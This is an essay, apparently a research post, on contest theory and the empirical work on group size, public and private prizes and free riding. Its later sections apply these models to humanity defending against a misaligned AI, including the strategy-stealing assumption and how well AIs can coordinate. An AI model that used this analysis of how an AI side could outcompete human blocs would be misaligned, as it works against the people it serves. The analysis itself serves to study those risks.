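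For the public prize, Mayoral and Ray imagine a religious group and a secular one disputing airtime on national television. An equal division gives each side half the airtime, and every member values this at half of a complete victory, whatever the group's size. If they fight, both sides make the same effort per person, so a group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. When the cost of effort is quadratic, a group prefers to fight if it has more than about 62% of the population. This threshold rises towards 71% as costs become linear and falls towards 50% as marginal cost rises more steeply, so a group above about 71% will fight in all these cases.

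These thresholds depend on there being only two groups. In a 2016 version of the paper, Mayoral and Ray give an example with three groups and nearly linear costs, where a group needs only about 40% of the population because its opponents want different things, which makes victory worth less to them. The same version shows that two groups would never fight over a public prize if money could fully compensate the side that gave way. Mayoral and Ray doubt that it could, since it is hard to put a price on religious representation or a share of political power.

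The result for public prizes also depends on what counts as an equal division. If the state allotted airtime in proportion to population, a group with 70% of the people would already have 70% of the airtime. Fighting would give it a 70% chance of winning all of it, so it could not gain by fighting even if fighting took no effort. Large groups fight in the model because a half share is less than they could expect to win by fighting. This is a fair description of a majority under a minority dictatorship, but a poor one of a majority that already wins elections.

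Since fighting wastes resources, the state could always offer a single discontented group enough to keep the peace, but it may not be able to satisfy several at once. With quadratic costs, a group with 10% of the population would want at least 15.6% of the oil, so seven such groups would together want more than the total.

### Measuring the prizes

Mayoral and Ray's data cover 145 countries from 1960 to 2006. They count an ethnic group separately in each country where it lives, which gives 1,475 cases. The groups' locations come from an atlas that Soviet ethnographers published in 1964. The atlas is out of date for some regions, but later conflicts cannot have affected the locations it records. A group counts as in conflict in any year when it fought the state and more than 25 people died in battle.

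Mayoral and Ray measured the private prize, oil, as the logarithm of the area of oil fields in each group's homeland multiplied by the world oil price. For the public prize, they used an index of missing political and civil rights from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on their freedoms. They reasoned that where people have few rights, a group has more to gain from either winning those rights or seizing the power of an unrestrained government. Because a war can lead a government to restrict rights, they used each country's average rating for 1972 to 1975 to explain only later conflicts.

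The main regressions compare groups within the same country in the same year, so national wealth or a change of government cannot explain the results by making the whole country more violent. Mayoral and Ray also controlled for whether the group had been in conflict the year before, whether it held national power, how far it lived from the capital, and the terrain and soil of its homeland.

### What they found

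Group size alone had no significant relationship with conflict (p = 0.555, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). When Mayoral and Ray allowed the effect of size to vary with the prize, both predictions held. The relationship between size and conflict was more negative for groups with more oil (p = 0.022) and more positive in countries with fewer rights (p = 0.036).

Mayoral and Ray estimated the effect of a group being larger by one standard deviation, or 23% of the country's population. Where oil is plentiful and people have full rights, the larger group is 4.03% less likely to be in conflict in a given year. Where there is no oil and people have the fewest rights, it is 5.5% more likely. These changes are relative. An average group is in conflict in about 4% of years, so the first change lowers the probability to about 3.8% and the second raises it to about 4.2%.

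Those differences are small partly because they cover a single year and hold the previous year's conflict constant. In these regressions, a group that fought last year is about 90 percentage points more likely to fight this year than one that did not. If a group's size and prizes stay the same, the yearly effects therefore build up to about ten times their initial size. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the larger group in a country without rights or oil spends a little over 6% of years in conflict instead of 4%.

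The theory predicts that when the prize is private enough, larger groups should fight less than smaller ones. Mayoral and Ray tested this without assuming that the effect of oil is linear. Larger groups fought more among those with no oil and less among those in the upper half of oil owners, although the evidence is strong only for the top quarter (p = 0.006, compared with 0.07 for the quarter below). Where both prizes were large, or both small, size made no clear difference.

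Results were mostly similar when Mayoral and Ray measured the private prize by mineral deposits or homeland size instead of oil, and the public prize by autocracy or exclusion from national power instead of missing rights. The evidence for public prizes is weaker. The effect of the public prize was no longer significant when the private prize was homeland size (p = 0.26), or when the public prize was child mortality and the private prize was oil (p = 0.14). When they left out East and Central Africa, which has 15% of the observations but 30% of the conflicts, neither prize had a significant effect in a regression that included both.

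The measure of rights is also the same for every group in a country. Comparing groups within a country accounts for anything that makes all of them more violent, but not for anything that affects large groups in particular. Countries with few rights in the early 1970s were often poor, and poverty might make it easier for large groups to rebel for reasons unrelated to the prize. Oil is better evidence because it varies between groups in the same country, and over time as prices change and companies discover new fields.

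The average group is also far smaller than the theory's thresholds for public prizes. It has 10% of its country's population, but would need 62% to fight over a public prize in the two-sided model with quadratic costs. Under that model, most groups in the data should never fight over a public prize. The regressions support the general prediction that size matters more when the prize is public, but they do not test the thresholds.

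### Other explanations

Oil may matter because it pays for weapons. A large group can finance a rebellion from its members, while a small one may need oil money. Mayoral and Ray reply that this could close the gap between large and small groups but could not reverse it, and in their data it reverses. Their reply is good if oil only makes up for what a small group lacks, but less convincing if oil income also lets it pay its fighters better than a large group can.

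Another possible explanation is a group's share of the nation's oil, which tends to be greater for larger groups. An earlier study by Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner linked that share to the outbreak of conflict. When Mayoral and Ray added it to their regressions, it had no significant effect. The effect of size combined with oil stayed about as large but became less certain, with a p-value of 0.10 once the public prize was also included.

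Bad treatment by governments does not seem to explain why small groups rebel more where there is oil. If it did, small groups should fight more than large ones even without oil, and they do not. The results also held when Mayoral and Ray looked only at groups without national power, which removes the most obvious difference in treatment. Large groups fight more over the public prize, which could be because small elites run many autocracies and the groups left to rebel are large. But the pattern was much the same when Mayoral and Ray dropped the autocracies with unusually small ruling groups.

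Mayoral and Ray test the mechanism most directly by controlling for oil per person instead of total oil. If large groups hold back because each member would get less, they should stop holding back once the amount per member is the same. With this control, the estimated effect of group size more than doubled and became significant, with larger groups fighting more. The theory predicts this result, which is hard to explain by small groups valuing independence more or being better at guerrilla warfare.

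They are less convincing when they dismiss free riding. They accept that Olson's argument could explain why small groups fight over oil, but say it predicts nothing about public prizes. The contest model with free riding does make a prediction. Suppose the burden of effort grows with its square, and both sides are so large that each person's burden is almost zero. Each side then has an even chance of winning a private prize, so any group with less than half the population expects more from fighting than from an equal division. The larger side has the better chance of winning a public prize, so any group with more than half the population prefers to fight. Free riders would produce the same pattern as united groups, so we cannot use it to tell which kind of group is fighting.

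Mayoral and Ray could not control for every rival explanation, but they estimated that the factors they left out would have to matter at least as much as all their controls combined to account for the results. Minor omissions are therefore less of a concern, provided the controls are a fair sample of everything that affects conflict.

### Fractionalization and polarization

Mayoral and Ray's study grew out of earlier work on whole countries. In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (2011), Esteban and Ray asked how much fighting to expect in a country already in conflict, given the sizes of its groups. The answer depends on two measures of ethnic division. Fractionalization is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups, which equals the sum of n(1 − n) over all groups, where n is a group's share of the population. Polarization, in its simplest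 form, is the sum of n²(1 − n), so small groups count for much less. The full version also gives more weight to groups whose preferences are further apart.

| Groups in the country | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| One of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Two of 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Four of 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Ten of 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Fractionalization keeps rising as a country splits into more groups of equal size, while polarization is highest with two equal halves. Esteban and Ray showed that in a large population

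intensity of conflict ≈ cohesion × [λ × polarization + (1 − λ) × fractionalization]

where intensity is the value of the effort people spend on fighting, relative to what is at stake. Cohesion is the weight members give to one another's gains, and λ is the degree of publicness. Squaring n in the polarization measure reflects the fact that size counts twice when the prize is public. A larger group has more people to contribute, and members who care about one another have more people to fight for. With a private prize, only the first of these applies.

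The formula is an approximation that sets each group's chance of winning equal to its share of the population. It therefore leaves out the tendency of small groups to fight harder per person over a private prize, which Pareto and Olson described. Esteban and Ray compared the formula with the exact solution in thousands of simulated societies and found a close correlation (0.88 or higher in their main simulations). The formula seems good enough for comparing countries, but it can't be used to determine which group in a country has the advantage.

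Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested the formula on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They used differences between languages to estimate how far apart groups' preferences were. Spanish and Catalan, for example, share seven branches of the language tree, while Spanish and Basque separate at the first. With everything else average, the probability of conflict in a five-year period rose from about 13% for a country at the 20th percentile of polarization to 29% for one at the 80th. Between the same percentiles of fractionalization, it rose from 12% to 25%.

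They then built an index of how public the prize was in each country, which rose with autocracy and fell with oil reserves. Polarization had more effect where the index was high (p = 0.001), and fractionalization had more effect where it was low (p = 0.003). Once the regressions included these interactions, neither measure of division had a significant effect of its own. This roughly matches the formula, which implies that polarization should not matter if nothing public is at stake. Adding survey-based estimates of cohesion gave similar results, but only for 53 countries.

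The finding about polarization is the more secure of the two. When Esteban and colleagues replaced their list of ethnic groups with a much finer list of languages, polarization remained significant but fractionalization did not. In *Diversity and Conflict*, Arbatli, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) argue that the decisive factor in why some countries have more internal conflict is diversity among individuals across the whole population, rather than fractionalization or polarization between ethnic groups. If they are right, the country-level estimates may partly reflect something other than group size. Mayoral and Ray's results are less exposed to this objection because comparing groups within a country removes the direct effect of national diversity.

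### Fighting, winning and surviving

All of this evidence is about who fights and how often. Mayoral and Ray did not record who won, and in their model the groups most eager to fight over oil usually lose. Their results are therefore compatible with large groups being more likely to win every kind of contest, and they do not test Esteban and Ray's earlier theorem about how the cost of effort affects the chance of winning. The records also leave out peaceful movements and fights between groups without state involvement, so they provide little evidence about lobbying, strikes or elections.

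They also do not show how groups overcome free riding. The model assumes that groups are united, and Mayoral and Ray acknowledged in the 2016 version that this neglects the problem. Esteban and colleagues estimated that members of groups in conflict give one another's gains about as much weight as their own, or more. They suggest this is because groups that could not get their members to contribute never started a war large enough to be counted. A study of actual wars will therefore tend to overstate how united a typical group is. Mayoral and Ray's data include groups that stayed at peace, but cannot show whether a group was content or was angry but unable to organise.

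No group in the sample was fighting for everyone's survival. The nearest comparison is probably a group that fights for democracy, because people outside it gain the same rights without fighting. Mayoral and Ray mention this benefit to outsiders, but their measure does not distinguish such a group from one that wants to run a dictatorship itself. The data therefore cannot show whether groups are less willing to fight when other people will share the benefits.

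The peaceful alternative may also differ from the one in the model, where ethnic groups compare fighting with an equal share of the prize. If a misaligned AI would kill everyone who did not resist, peace would be worth nothing, and a group of any size would do better to fight, whether the prize was public or private. Size would affect the decision only if the AI left people something worth keeping. For a public prize, the model then implies that a large coalition would refuse terms that a small one would accept, because the large one is more likely to win.

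## Do large groups win in experiments?

Unlike the data on ethnic conflicts, laboratory experiments can show which side wins and how much each person contributes. In a typical experiment, each student starts a round with some money and decides how much to spend on improving their group's chance of winning a prize. Students don't get back what they spend, even if their group wins.

Sheremeta's review covers experiments on group contests up to 2015. People nearly always spent more than theory predicts, sometimes five times as much. In every experiment that compared groups of different sizes, the larger group was more likely to win, even in some where theory predicted that the smaller one would be. Olson was partly right about individuals, since members of larger groups often contributed less than members of smaller ones, but the difference was too small to cancel out the advantage of numbers.

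### Four people against one

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, had groups of four compete with each other and with single individuals. The contest followed the basic model, with linear costs and a public prize. (Sheremeta describes the prize as split equally, but the prediction he gives, that each group will spend a quarter of the prize, is correct only if it is public.)

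In experiments, one person was unlikely to beat a group of four. In theory, the two sides should have an even chance, because the group's members free ride and the group as a whole spends the same as its single opponent, a quarter of what the prize is worth to one winner. In the experiments, individuals spent more than that, and groups spent far more than individuals.

In this experiment and a similar one by Ahn and colleagues, groups spent up to five times what was predicted for free riders. Members may have been spending partly for one another's sake, but even a united group of four would spend only four times as much as a group of free riders.

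In another version of the experiment, members could punish one another, and spending rose to as much as nine times the prediction. At that level, a group spends 2.25 times what the prize is worth to one member. With an even chance of winning, its four members can expect total winnings of only twice the prize's value to one member, so they lose money on average. Punishment overcame free riding, but neither group gained an advantage because both could use it. Sheremeta also cites a study by Sääksvuori and colleagues in which groups that could punish their members did better than groups that could not.

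### When the winners split the prize

Sheremeta describes an experiment by Kugler and colleagues in which groups of three competed with groups of five for money that the winners split equally. Theory predicts that each member of the smaller group will contribute 7.8 and each member of the larger group 2.8, which gives the larger group about a 37% chance of winning. In the experiment, however, the larger group was more likely to win.

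In *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, Zhang (2016) used the same group sizes but gave each student a single token to contribute or keep. The group with more contributors was certain to win 18 tokens, which gave each member 6 if the smaller group won or 3.6 if the larger one did. If the groups tied, each got half the prize.

These rules help the larger group, because four of its members can outbid the entire smaller group, but it is hard for them to decide which four should contribute. In one equilibrium, members of the larger group almost always keep their tokens and the group loses 81% of the time. In the other, most people on both sides contribute and the larger group wins about two thirds of the time. The table compares the results of four versions of the experiment with the second equilibrium, which was closer to what students did.

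| Version | Larger side wins | Tie | Smaller side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, no communication | 67.1% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| No communication | 56.7% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Members can chat before deciding | 88.3% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Members must agree and share the cost | 89.3% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| One person with 5 tokens against one with 3 | 85.9% | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Without communication, the larger group won more often than the smaller one, but less often than this equilibrium predicts, so the result doesn't show that theory underestimates large groups in general. Poor coordination was the main reason the larger group didn't win more often. In some rounds too few members contributed, and in others all five did when four would have been enough.

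Letting group members chat for ninety seconds solved most of this problem. Members of the larger groups agreed to take turns contributing, and they won about as often as a single person with five tokens. Members of the smaller groups expected this and often gave up, contributing nothing in 59% of rounds, compared with 7.5% when nobody could communicate. Including the tokens they kept, members of the larger groups earned an average of about 3.6 tokens a round with chat and 3.0 without it, while members of the smaller groups earned 1.1 with chat and 2.2 without. Members of the larger groups earned more even without chat, although they split the prize more ways.

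Rapoport and Bornstein found similar results in 1989 with groups of three and five competing for a public prize. The larger group won more often, and communication increased contributions only in the larger group. But the two experiments differ in other ways, such as how many rounds the students played, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the prize.

The largest groups in Sheremeta's comparison come from Levine and Palfrey's experiments on voting, published in 2007. Turnout fell as the number of voters grew, but the larger side was still more likely to win. According to Zhang, turnout was below the theoretical prediction with three voters, close to it with nine, and above it with 27 or 51. People's departures from selfish behaviour therefore did more to raise turnout in the larger electorates, at least up to 51 voters.

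### Why larger groups do better than predicted

None of these experiments tests Esteban and Ray's condition. When students could choose how much to spend, costs were linear, so in theory the larger group had an even chance of winning at best. This makes the success of large groups more striking, but rising marginal costs cannot explain it. Sheremeta mentions such costs as a subject for future research.

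One experiment in the review used physical work, which does become harder as people tire. Erev and colleagues paid people to pick oranges and found that they picked 35% more when their team competed with another for a bonus. Output also tended to rise over time under competition and fall without it. But the experiment compared ways of paying the pickers, not group sizes.

People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. Even in contests between individuals, who have no teammates to help, the median excess spending in 30 experiments was 72%. One member's pleasure in winning doesn't reduce another's, so a prize that the experimenter meant to be wholly private may have a public part. With linear costs, however, that public part could not make the larger group the favourite.

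Another explanation is loyalty to one's own group, which researchers call parochial altruism when it comes with hostility towards outsiders. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured how cooperative people were in a separate game before a group conflict, and concluded that parochial altruism drove the conflict. In *Intergroup conflict with intragroup altruism*, Hu and Treich (2018) showed theoretically that larger groups are more likely to win if their members care enough about one another.

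Loyalty can explain more for some prizes than for others. Suppose costs are linear and each person values a teammate's gain half as much as their own. If a group of four competes with one person for a public prize, each member of the group acts as if the prize were worth 2.5 times as much, and the group has a 71% chance of winning. But if groups of three and five compete for a sum that the winners will split, the larger group has only a 47% chance. Even if people valued their teammates' gains as much as their own, its chance would be only 50%.

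Loyalty of this kind could therefore explain Abbink and colleagues' 2010 results. It could not explain Kugler and colleagues' results on its own, but it might if people also enjoy winning. Suppose the groups of three and five are competing for 150, and winning itself feels worth 20 to each member of the winning group. If people again value a teammate's gain at half of their own, the larger group has about a 52% chance of winning.

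March and Sahm (2021), in *Parochial altruism and the absence of the group size paradox*, tested loyalty with a contest in which it should not affect the odds. March and Sahm (2023), in *The perks of being in the smaller team*, describe the design. Six people compete individually for 600 points. Two of them also compete as a team against the other four, and the winning team splits another 600 points equally. Each person chooses one level of spending, which counts in both contests.

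Someone who spends more helps teammates win the team prize but reduces their chances of winning the individual one. At the predicted levels of spending, these effects cancel out, so a person who cares about teammates has no reason to spend more. Hostility towards the other team should increase both teams' spending by the same amount. Theory therefore predicts that each team will spend 300 points and have an even chance of winning, however loyal its members are.

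The teams of four actually spent an average of 543 points and the teams of two spent 384. The larger teams won 60% of the time. March and Sahm concluded that something besides loyalty was helping the larger teams, but that its effect faded as people gained experience. Over all 20 rounds, each member of a larger team spent 61 points more than predicted and each member of a smaller team spent 42 more. In the last ten rounds the figures were 49 and 46, which implies the larger team's chance of winning had fallen to about 56%.

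People's uncertainty about how much to spend could produce this pattern. If members of both teams spent similar amounts more or less at random, the team of four would outspend the team of two, and the difference would shrink as they learned. March and Sahm called their evidence preliminary, and it comes from only 54 students. In *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) replaced people's teammates or opponents with choices that earlier participants had made, and found no overall effect on effort. This gives some reason to doubt that loyalty is the main explanation.

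In March and Sahm's experiment, members of the smaller teams earned more from the contests on average (€9.56) than members of the larger teams (€8.34), although the smaller teams usually lost. Their members expected a larger share of the team prize, and their higher individual spending gave them a better chance of the individual prize.

Being in a group can also make people more willing to fight. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) found in *Do groups fight more* that people chose conflict more often in a group than alone, especially when two people faced a single opponent. Mayoral and Ray's theory predicts that size has the opposite effect when the winners must divide the prize. People may think more about their chance of winning than about their share, or having an ally may make fighting more attractive in itself.

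### Defending what one already has

Most group contests in the laboratory are symmetrical, meaning that both sides want the same prize. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues studied contests in which one group attacked and the other tried to keep what it had (*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, 2016). Three attackers faced three defenders, and each person started with 20 units of money. If the attackers contributed more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left and divided it. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not spent.

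Defenders in this game have something like a public prize, because each keeps his or her own money if the defence succeeds, however many other defenders there are. Attackers have to divide their spoils. With three people on each side, an attacker's share of the spoils is as large as the average defender's loss, so this difference doesn't affect how much people have at stake. It would if the groups varied in size, because adding attackers would reduce each attacker's share, while adding defenders would not reduce what any defender could save. De Dreu and colleagues always used groups of three, so their experiment does not show whether numbers help a defence.

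The defenders survived 77.5% of attacks in the basic version of the game and about 70% across all the experiments. Much of their success came from the rules, which counted a tie as a successful defence. In theory, selfish players would have survived about 68% of the time. The rest came from attackers contributing less than predicted (about 7.7 of their 20 units instead of 10.2) and defenders contributing slightly more (10.6 instead of 9.8).

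Attackers also had more trouble coordinating. When members could punish one another, the proportion of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but attacks were no more successful. When members decided one after another and could see earlier decisions, the attackers' success rate rose from 20% to 35%. The defenders' advantage therefore depended partly on the attackers' poor coordination, and copies of an AI that acted as one might not have that weakness.

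De Dreu and colleagues point out that attackers also lose most of the time in wars between states, hostile takeovers and group hunting by animals. This similarity is only weak evidence that the causes are the same. States choose when to attack, for example, and prey can often run away.

### When everyone has to do their part

In the collective-risk games that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, a group has no opponent, but everyone risks losing everything if the group's contributions fall short of a target. Suppose six people have 40 each and must raise 120 together. Someone who expects the others to give 20 each can give 20 and be sure of keeping the other 20, or give nothing, which means missing the target and perhaps losing all 40. A person who cares only about the average outcome should give if the chance of losing everything is above one half.

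The same calculation applies in a group of 100 if the target rises to 2,000. Each person still has as much to lose, and each contribution is still necessary if everyone else gives exactly 20. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who fails to contribute. If each person has a 95% chance of giving their share and nobody gives extra to cover a shortfall, the chance that everyone else gives their share is 77% in the group of six and less than 1% in the group of 100.

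Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Their 142 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the others do, each person earns more by defecting, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. In the basic version, everyone earned at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These rates were the same at every group size, so cooperation was no harder to sustain in a large group once everyone expected it.

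Cooperation nevertheless fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what others will do. If each of the other players has an even chance of starting out willing to cooperate, the chance that they all are is 1 in 2 in a pair and 1 in 256 in a group of nine.

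Cooperation fell sharply in a second version of the experiment, in which players used a slider to choose any level between full cooperation and defection. In Esteban and Ray's model, large groups benefit from dividing work into small contributions. This experiment suggests that the option of doing a little can also make people less willing to do a lot. However, its costs were linear, so spreading the same work among more players did not reduce the total cost.

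Experiments on voluntary contributions to a shared fund often give the opposite result. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one in which Diederich and colleagues divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. In another, by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return on each contribution was low, but less when it was high.

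The way the benefit of a contribution changes with group size may explain part of this difference. In the usual shared-fund experiment, a contribution pays a fixed amount to every member, so its total benefit grows with the group. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's basic game, cooperating costs a player 4. It gives the other player 8 in a pair, but only 1 to each of the other eight players in a group of nine. The total benefit stays the same but is divided among more people, as with a private prize. Effort that improves everyone's chance of survival is more like a contribution to the shared fund. The fall to 13% therefore probably overstates how much size would reduce cooperation in a conflict over survival, unless a few defectors can ruin everyone else's efforts.

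### From a few students to billions of people

The experiments are good evidence that people in small groups free ride less than selfish people would. It is much harder to say what billions of people would do, because the largest groups in these studies had 100 members and humanity is 80 million times larger.

Even a little generosity would make an enormous difference at that scale. Members of March and Sahm's larger teams spent 61 points more than predicted in an average round, worth 61 cents if the round was one of the two that counted for payment. If 8 billion people each gave 61 cents to defend humanity, they would raise nearly €5 billion. In the earlier example, where survival was worth $10 million to each person, 8 billion purely selfish people would have contributed at most $2.5 million in total.

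But a member of a team of four can see that spending matters. If both teams would otherwise have spent 300 points and one member spends an extra 61, that team's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. No ordinary person could have a comparable effect on a conflict involving all of humanity. Experiments with 51 voters or 100 contributors suggest that people do not stop contributing as soon as their influence becomes small, but each participant still had far more influence than one person among billions would.

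The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Overspending by 61 cents matters little, and people might be more careful with a month's wages. But students competing for a few euros have little reason to exhaust themselves, while people fighting for their lives might work so hard that further effort quickly becomes more difficult. According to Esteban and Ray's theory, that would help the larger group. The extra advantage of March and Sahm's larger teams shrank as people played more rounds, but people might face a conflict over survival only once, with no earlier rounds in which to learn to free ride.

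Experiments also remove some of the obstacles that large groups face outside the laboratory. The students have already turned up, and they know the rules, the prize and who is on their side. They have therefore already incurred most of the fixed cost that, in Pecorino and Temimi's model, can stop a large group from acting at all. The experimenter also gives them a way to chat or to punish free riders.

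Earlier experiments had found that small groups could form institutions that punished free riders or enforced commitments to contribute, and that these institutions increased cooperation. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that groups of eight or twelve almost never managed to form one. This suggests that a large coalition would struggle to create its institutions during a conflict. The finding is less relevant to countries, which already have governments that can tax and conscript their citizens.

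## What free riding costs a divided side against a united one

Taxes and conscription matter because large groups have the most to lose from free riding. In the contest model, the best effort for a united group of N members meets the same condition as the effort of members who decide alone, except that w, what each member stands to win, is multiplied by N. Uniting a group therefore has the same effect on its effort as giving each selfish member N times as much to win.

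In the formula for the odds between two groups, putting Nw in place of w multiplies a group's odds by N^(1/(1+α)). Against a single opponent with the same costs, who has nobody to free ride on, a group of N has these odds of winning:

| Prize | United group | Members decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public | N | N^(α/(1+α)) |
| Private | N^(α/(1+α)) | N^((α−1)/(1+α)) |

Suppose that 99 equal human blocs face one misaligned AI. Each bloc acts as a single person would, and the AI has the same costs as a bloc and values victory as much as each bloc does. If the blocs unite and the prize is public, they win 99% of the time whatever α is. At those odds, another unit of effort is worth as much to the blocs together as it is to the AI, and because each bloc has the same costs as the AI, it works exactly as hard. If each bloc chooses its own effort separately, the human side has the same chances as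 the 99 people against one in the earlier table, 50% with linear costs and 91% with quadratic costs.

If each unit of effort costs 1 and victory is worth 990 to each bloc, a bloc supplies 9.8 units when the blocs are united and an average of 2.5 when they are divided. Free riding saves each bloc about 7 units of effort, but when all of them do it, each loses about 485 in expected winnings. The AI supplies 9.8 units against united blocs and 247.5 against divided ones, because each unit of its effort raises its chance of winning by more when the other side is weak.

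The table also shows that a united group fighting for a private prize has the same chance of winning as a divided group fighting for a public one at every value of α, not only when costs are linear. Mayoral and Ray get the same result for a united ethnic group fighting over oil. In the notation used here, if a group has a share m of the population, its odds of winning are (m/(1 − m))^(α/(1+α)), so a group with 99% of the population wins 91% of the time when costs are quadratic.

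A group can get most of the benefit of unity without being completely united. If each of the 99 blocs values another bloc's gain at a tenth of its own, each acts as if victory were worth 10.8 times as much to it. The human side then wins about 92% of the time with linear costs and 97% with quadratic costs.

Division within the blocs hurts the human side much more than division between them. If all 8 billion people decided alone, while the AI remained as strong and as motivated as one united bloc of about 81 million people, the human side would win about 0.1% of the time with quadratic costs and 5% with cubic costs. It would be more likely than not to win only if marginal cost rose very steeply. If α were 5, for example, its chance would be 69%.

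These percentages are useful for comparing the effects of unity, costs and the kind of prize, but they aren't forecasts. They come from a model in which total effort determines each side's chance of winning, so they leave out surprise, secrecy and the possibility that one side's effort is more effective than the other's.

### Why the symmetry argument doesn't need unity

The argument Christiano took from Jessica Taylor also gives 99%, but does not require the blocs to work together. In Taylor's games, where the players divide a fixed total, each of the 99 blocs independently copies the opposing minority's strategy, including any randomization.

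Players within a bloc may need to coordinate, but only as well as the minority does. Taylor thought this was an advantage, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than a large one can spy on it. The blocs do have to know the minority's strategy and be able to adapt it to their own circumstances.

Taylor also showed that a majority that acts together can sometimes get nearly everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number divide the total. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number is certain to win, and each outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the number and getting a share.

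The contest model gives the same result as the symmetry argument if each bloc fights for itself and keeps whatever it wins. With 100 equal contestants, each has a 1% chance, so one of the 99 human blocs wins 99% of the time. If the human blocs instead agree in advance to share their winnings equally, and costs are linear, the AI wins 99% of the time. Blocs that keep their own winnings have no reason to free ride, but they waste a lot of effort competing with one another. For a prize of 990, each contestant can expect only about 0.1 after costs.

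A bloc cannot keep survival to itself. If one bloc defeats the AI, the people in the other 98 also live, so each would rather leave the fighting to the others. The symmetry argument is therefore stronger for influence over the future, which people can divide, than for survival. Each bloc could still match the AI's effort, but doing so would no longer be in the bloc's interest.

### Christiano's ninth and eleventh failures

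Christiano's premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain about as much. He listed eleven ways it might fail. The ninth is that AIs may coordinate with one another better than people do. This matters little if there is a single AI no larger than each human bloc. It matters more if many AIs can act as one while people cannot, because free riding then weakens only the human side.

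People could copy this strategy by letting AIs that share their goals negotiate and enforce agreements for them. If AIs become better at coordination gradually, people may also have time to notice and respond. But these AIs can help only after someone persuades people or governments to hand over the decisions, and each may prefer to keep its freedom while the others commit themselves.

The eleventh failure is that people also spend resources on things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano replied that this may give AIs a one-time advantage but does not change how the competition works. Suppose people control 99% of all resources and the AI controls the other 1%, but only a tenth of the people's share belongs to those who save and invest as much as the AI does. Those people still start with almost ten times as much as the AI, and their lead need not shrink each year.

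Another contributor to the forum, Wei Dai, called this reply too glib because, if people would care more about the long run after thinking it over, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they would have wanted. Christiano answered that he was also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-run future. He added that people could also fail by handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

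Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has since argued in a talk that the problem could be permanent. Even if people learn to align AI, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to values that favour growth and power for their own sake. If the AI's resources grew by 5% a year and people's by 4%, people would lose a 99 to 1 lead in about 480 years. Christiano's reply works only if some people are willing to save as single-mindedly as the AI does, for as long as the competition lasts.

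In a contest over survival, the size of the one-time advantage depends on whether people are united. If the AI values victory ten times as much as each bloc does, united blocs still win 91% of the time with linear costs and 97% with quadratic costs. Divided blocs win 9% and 76% of the time, respectively. Free riding makes each of the 99 blocs act as if victory were worth only 1/99 of its value to all of them together, so divided blocs are already much weaker before any further loss of motivation.

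### Paying members by effort

To reduce free riding, groups can use what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards and penalties that depend on what each person does. A group fighting for a private prize can use the prize itself as an incentive. In 1991 Shmuel Nitzan studied a rule under which the winners divide part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort.

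The table applies the rule to the 99 blocs when they compete with the AI for a sum of 990 and costs are linear.

| How the blocs would divide 990 | Chance of winning | Each bloc expects after costs |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1% | 0.1 |
| Half equally, half by effort | 50% | 2.5 |
| All by effort | 99% | 0.1 |

Distributing the whole prize according to effort makes the group almost certain to win, because each member expects the same return on effort as someone fighting for himself. But members also compete with one another for shares, and they spend nearly the prize's full value doing so. Nitzan and Ueda, who credit Amartya Sen with this point, therefore expect a leader who cares about the members' welfare to distribute only part of the prize according to effort and the rest equally. For a wholly private prize whose value to a member is proportional to the amount received, their formula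 sets the fraction distributed according to effort equal to the group's chance of losing. A strong group can therefore distribute most of the prize equally, while a weak one has to rely more on incentives.

In Nitzan and Ueda's model, each group's leader chooses a rule that other groups cannot see, and members then decide how hard to work. Nitzan and Ueda conclude that a larger group is always more likely to win than a smaller one, unless the prize is purely private and marginal cost stays flat over some range of effort. If marginal cost always rises, a large group that uses the best rule has the advantage even for a private prize, because its members make the same effort as a united group.

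### When there is too little to divide

Nitzan and Ueda's model leaves out wholly public prizes, since a group cannot give a hard-working member a larger share of something that everyone already has in full. Their formula also shows why a mostly public prize causes difficulty. For Esteban and Ray's mixed prize, the best fraction of the private part to pay by effort is

(1 − p) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the public part as a share of what one member would receive. A group cannot pay out more than all of the private part, so the private share of the prize has to be at least as large as the group's chance of losing. In an even contest, half of the value of winning has to be private. Nitzan and Ueda restrict their conclusion about large groups to cases in which every group has enough to pay out, which rules out contests where the prize is nearly all public for both sides.

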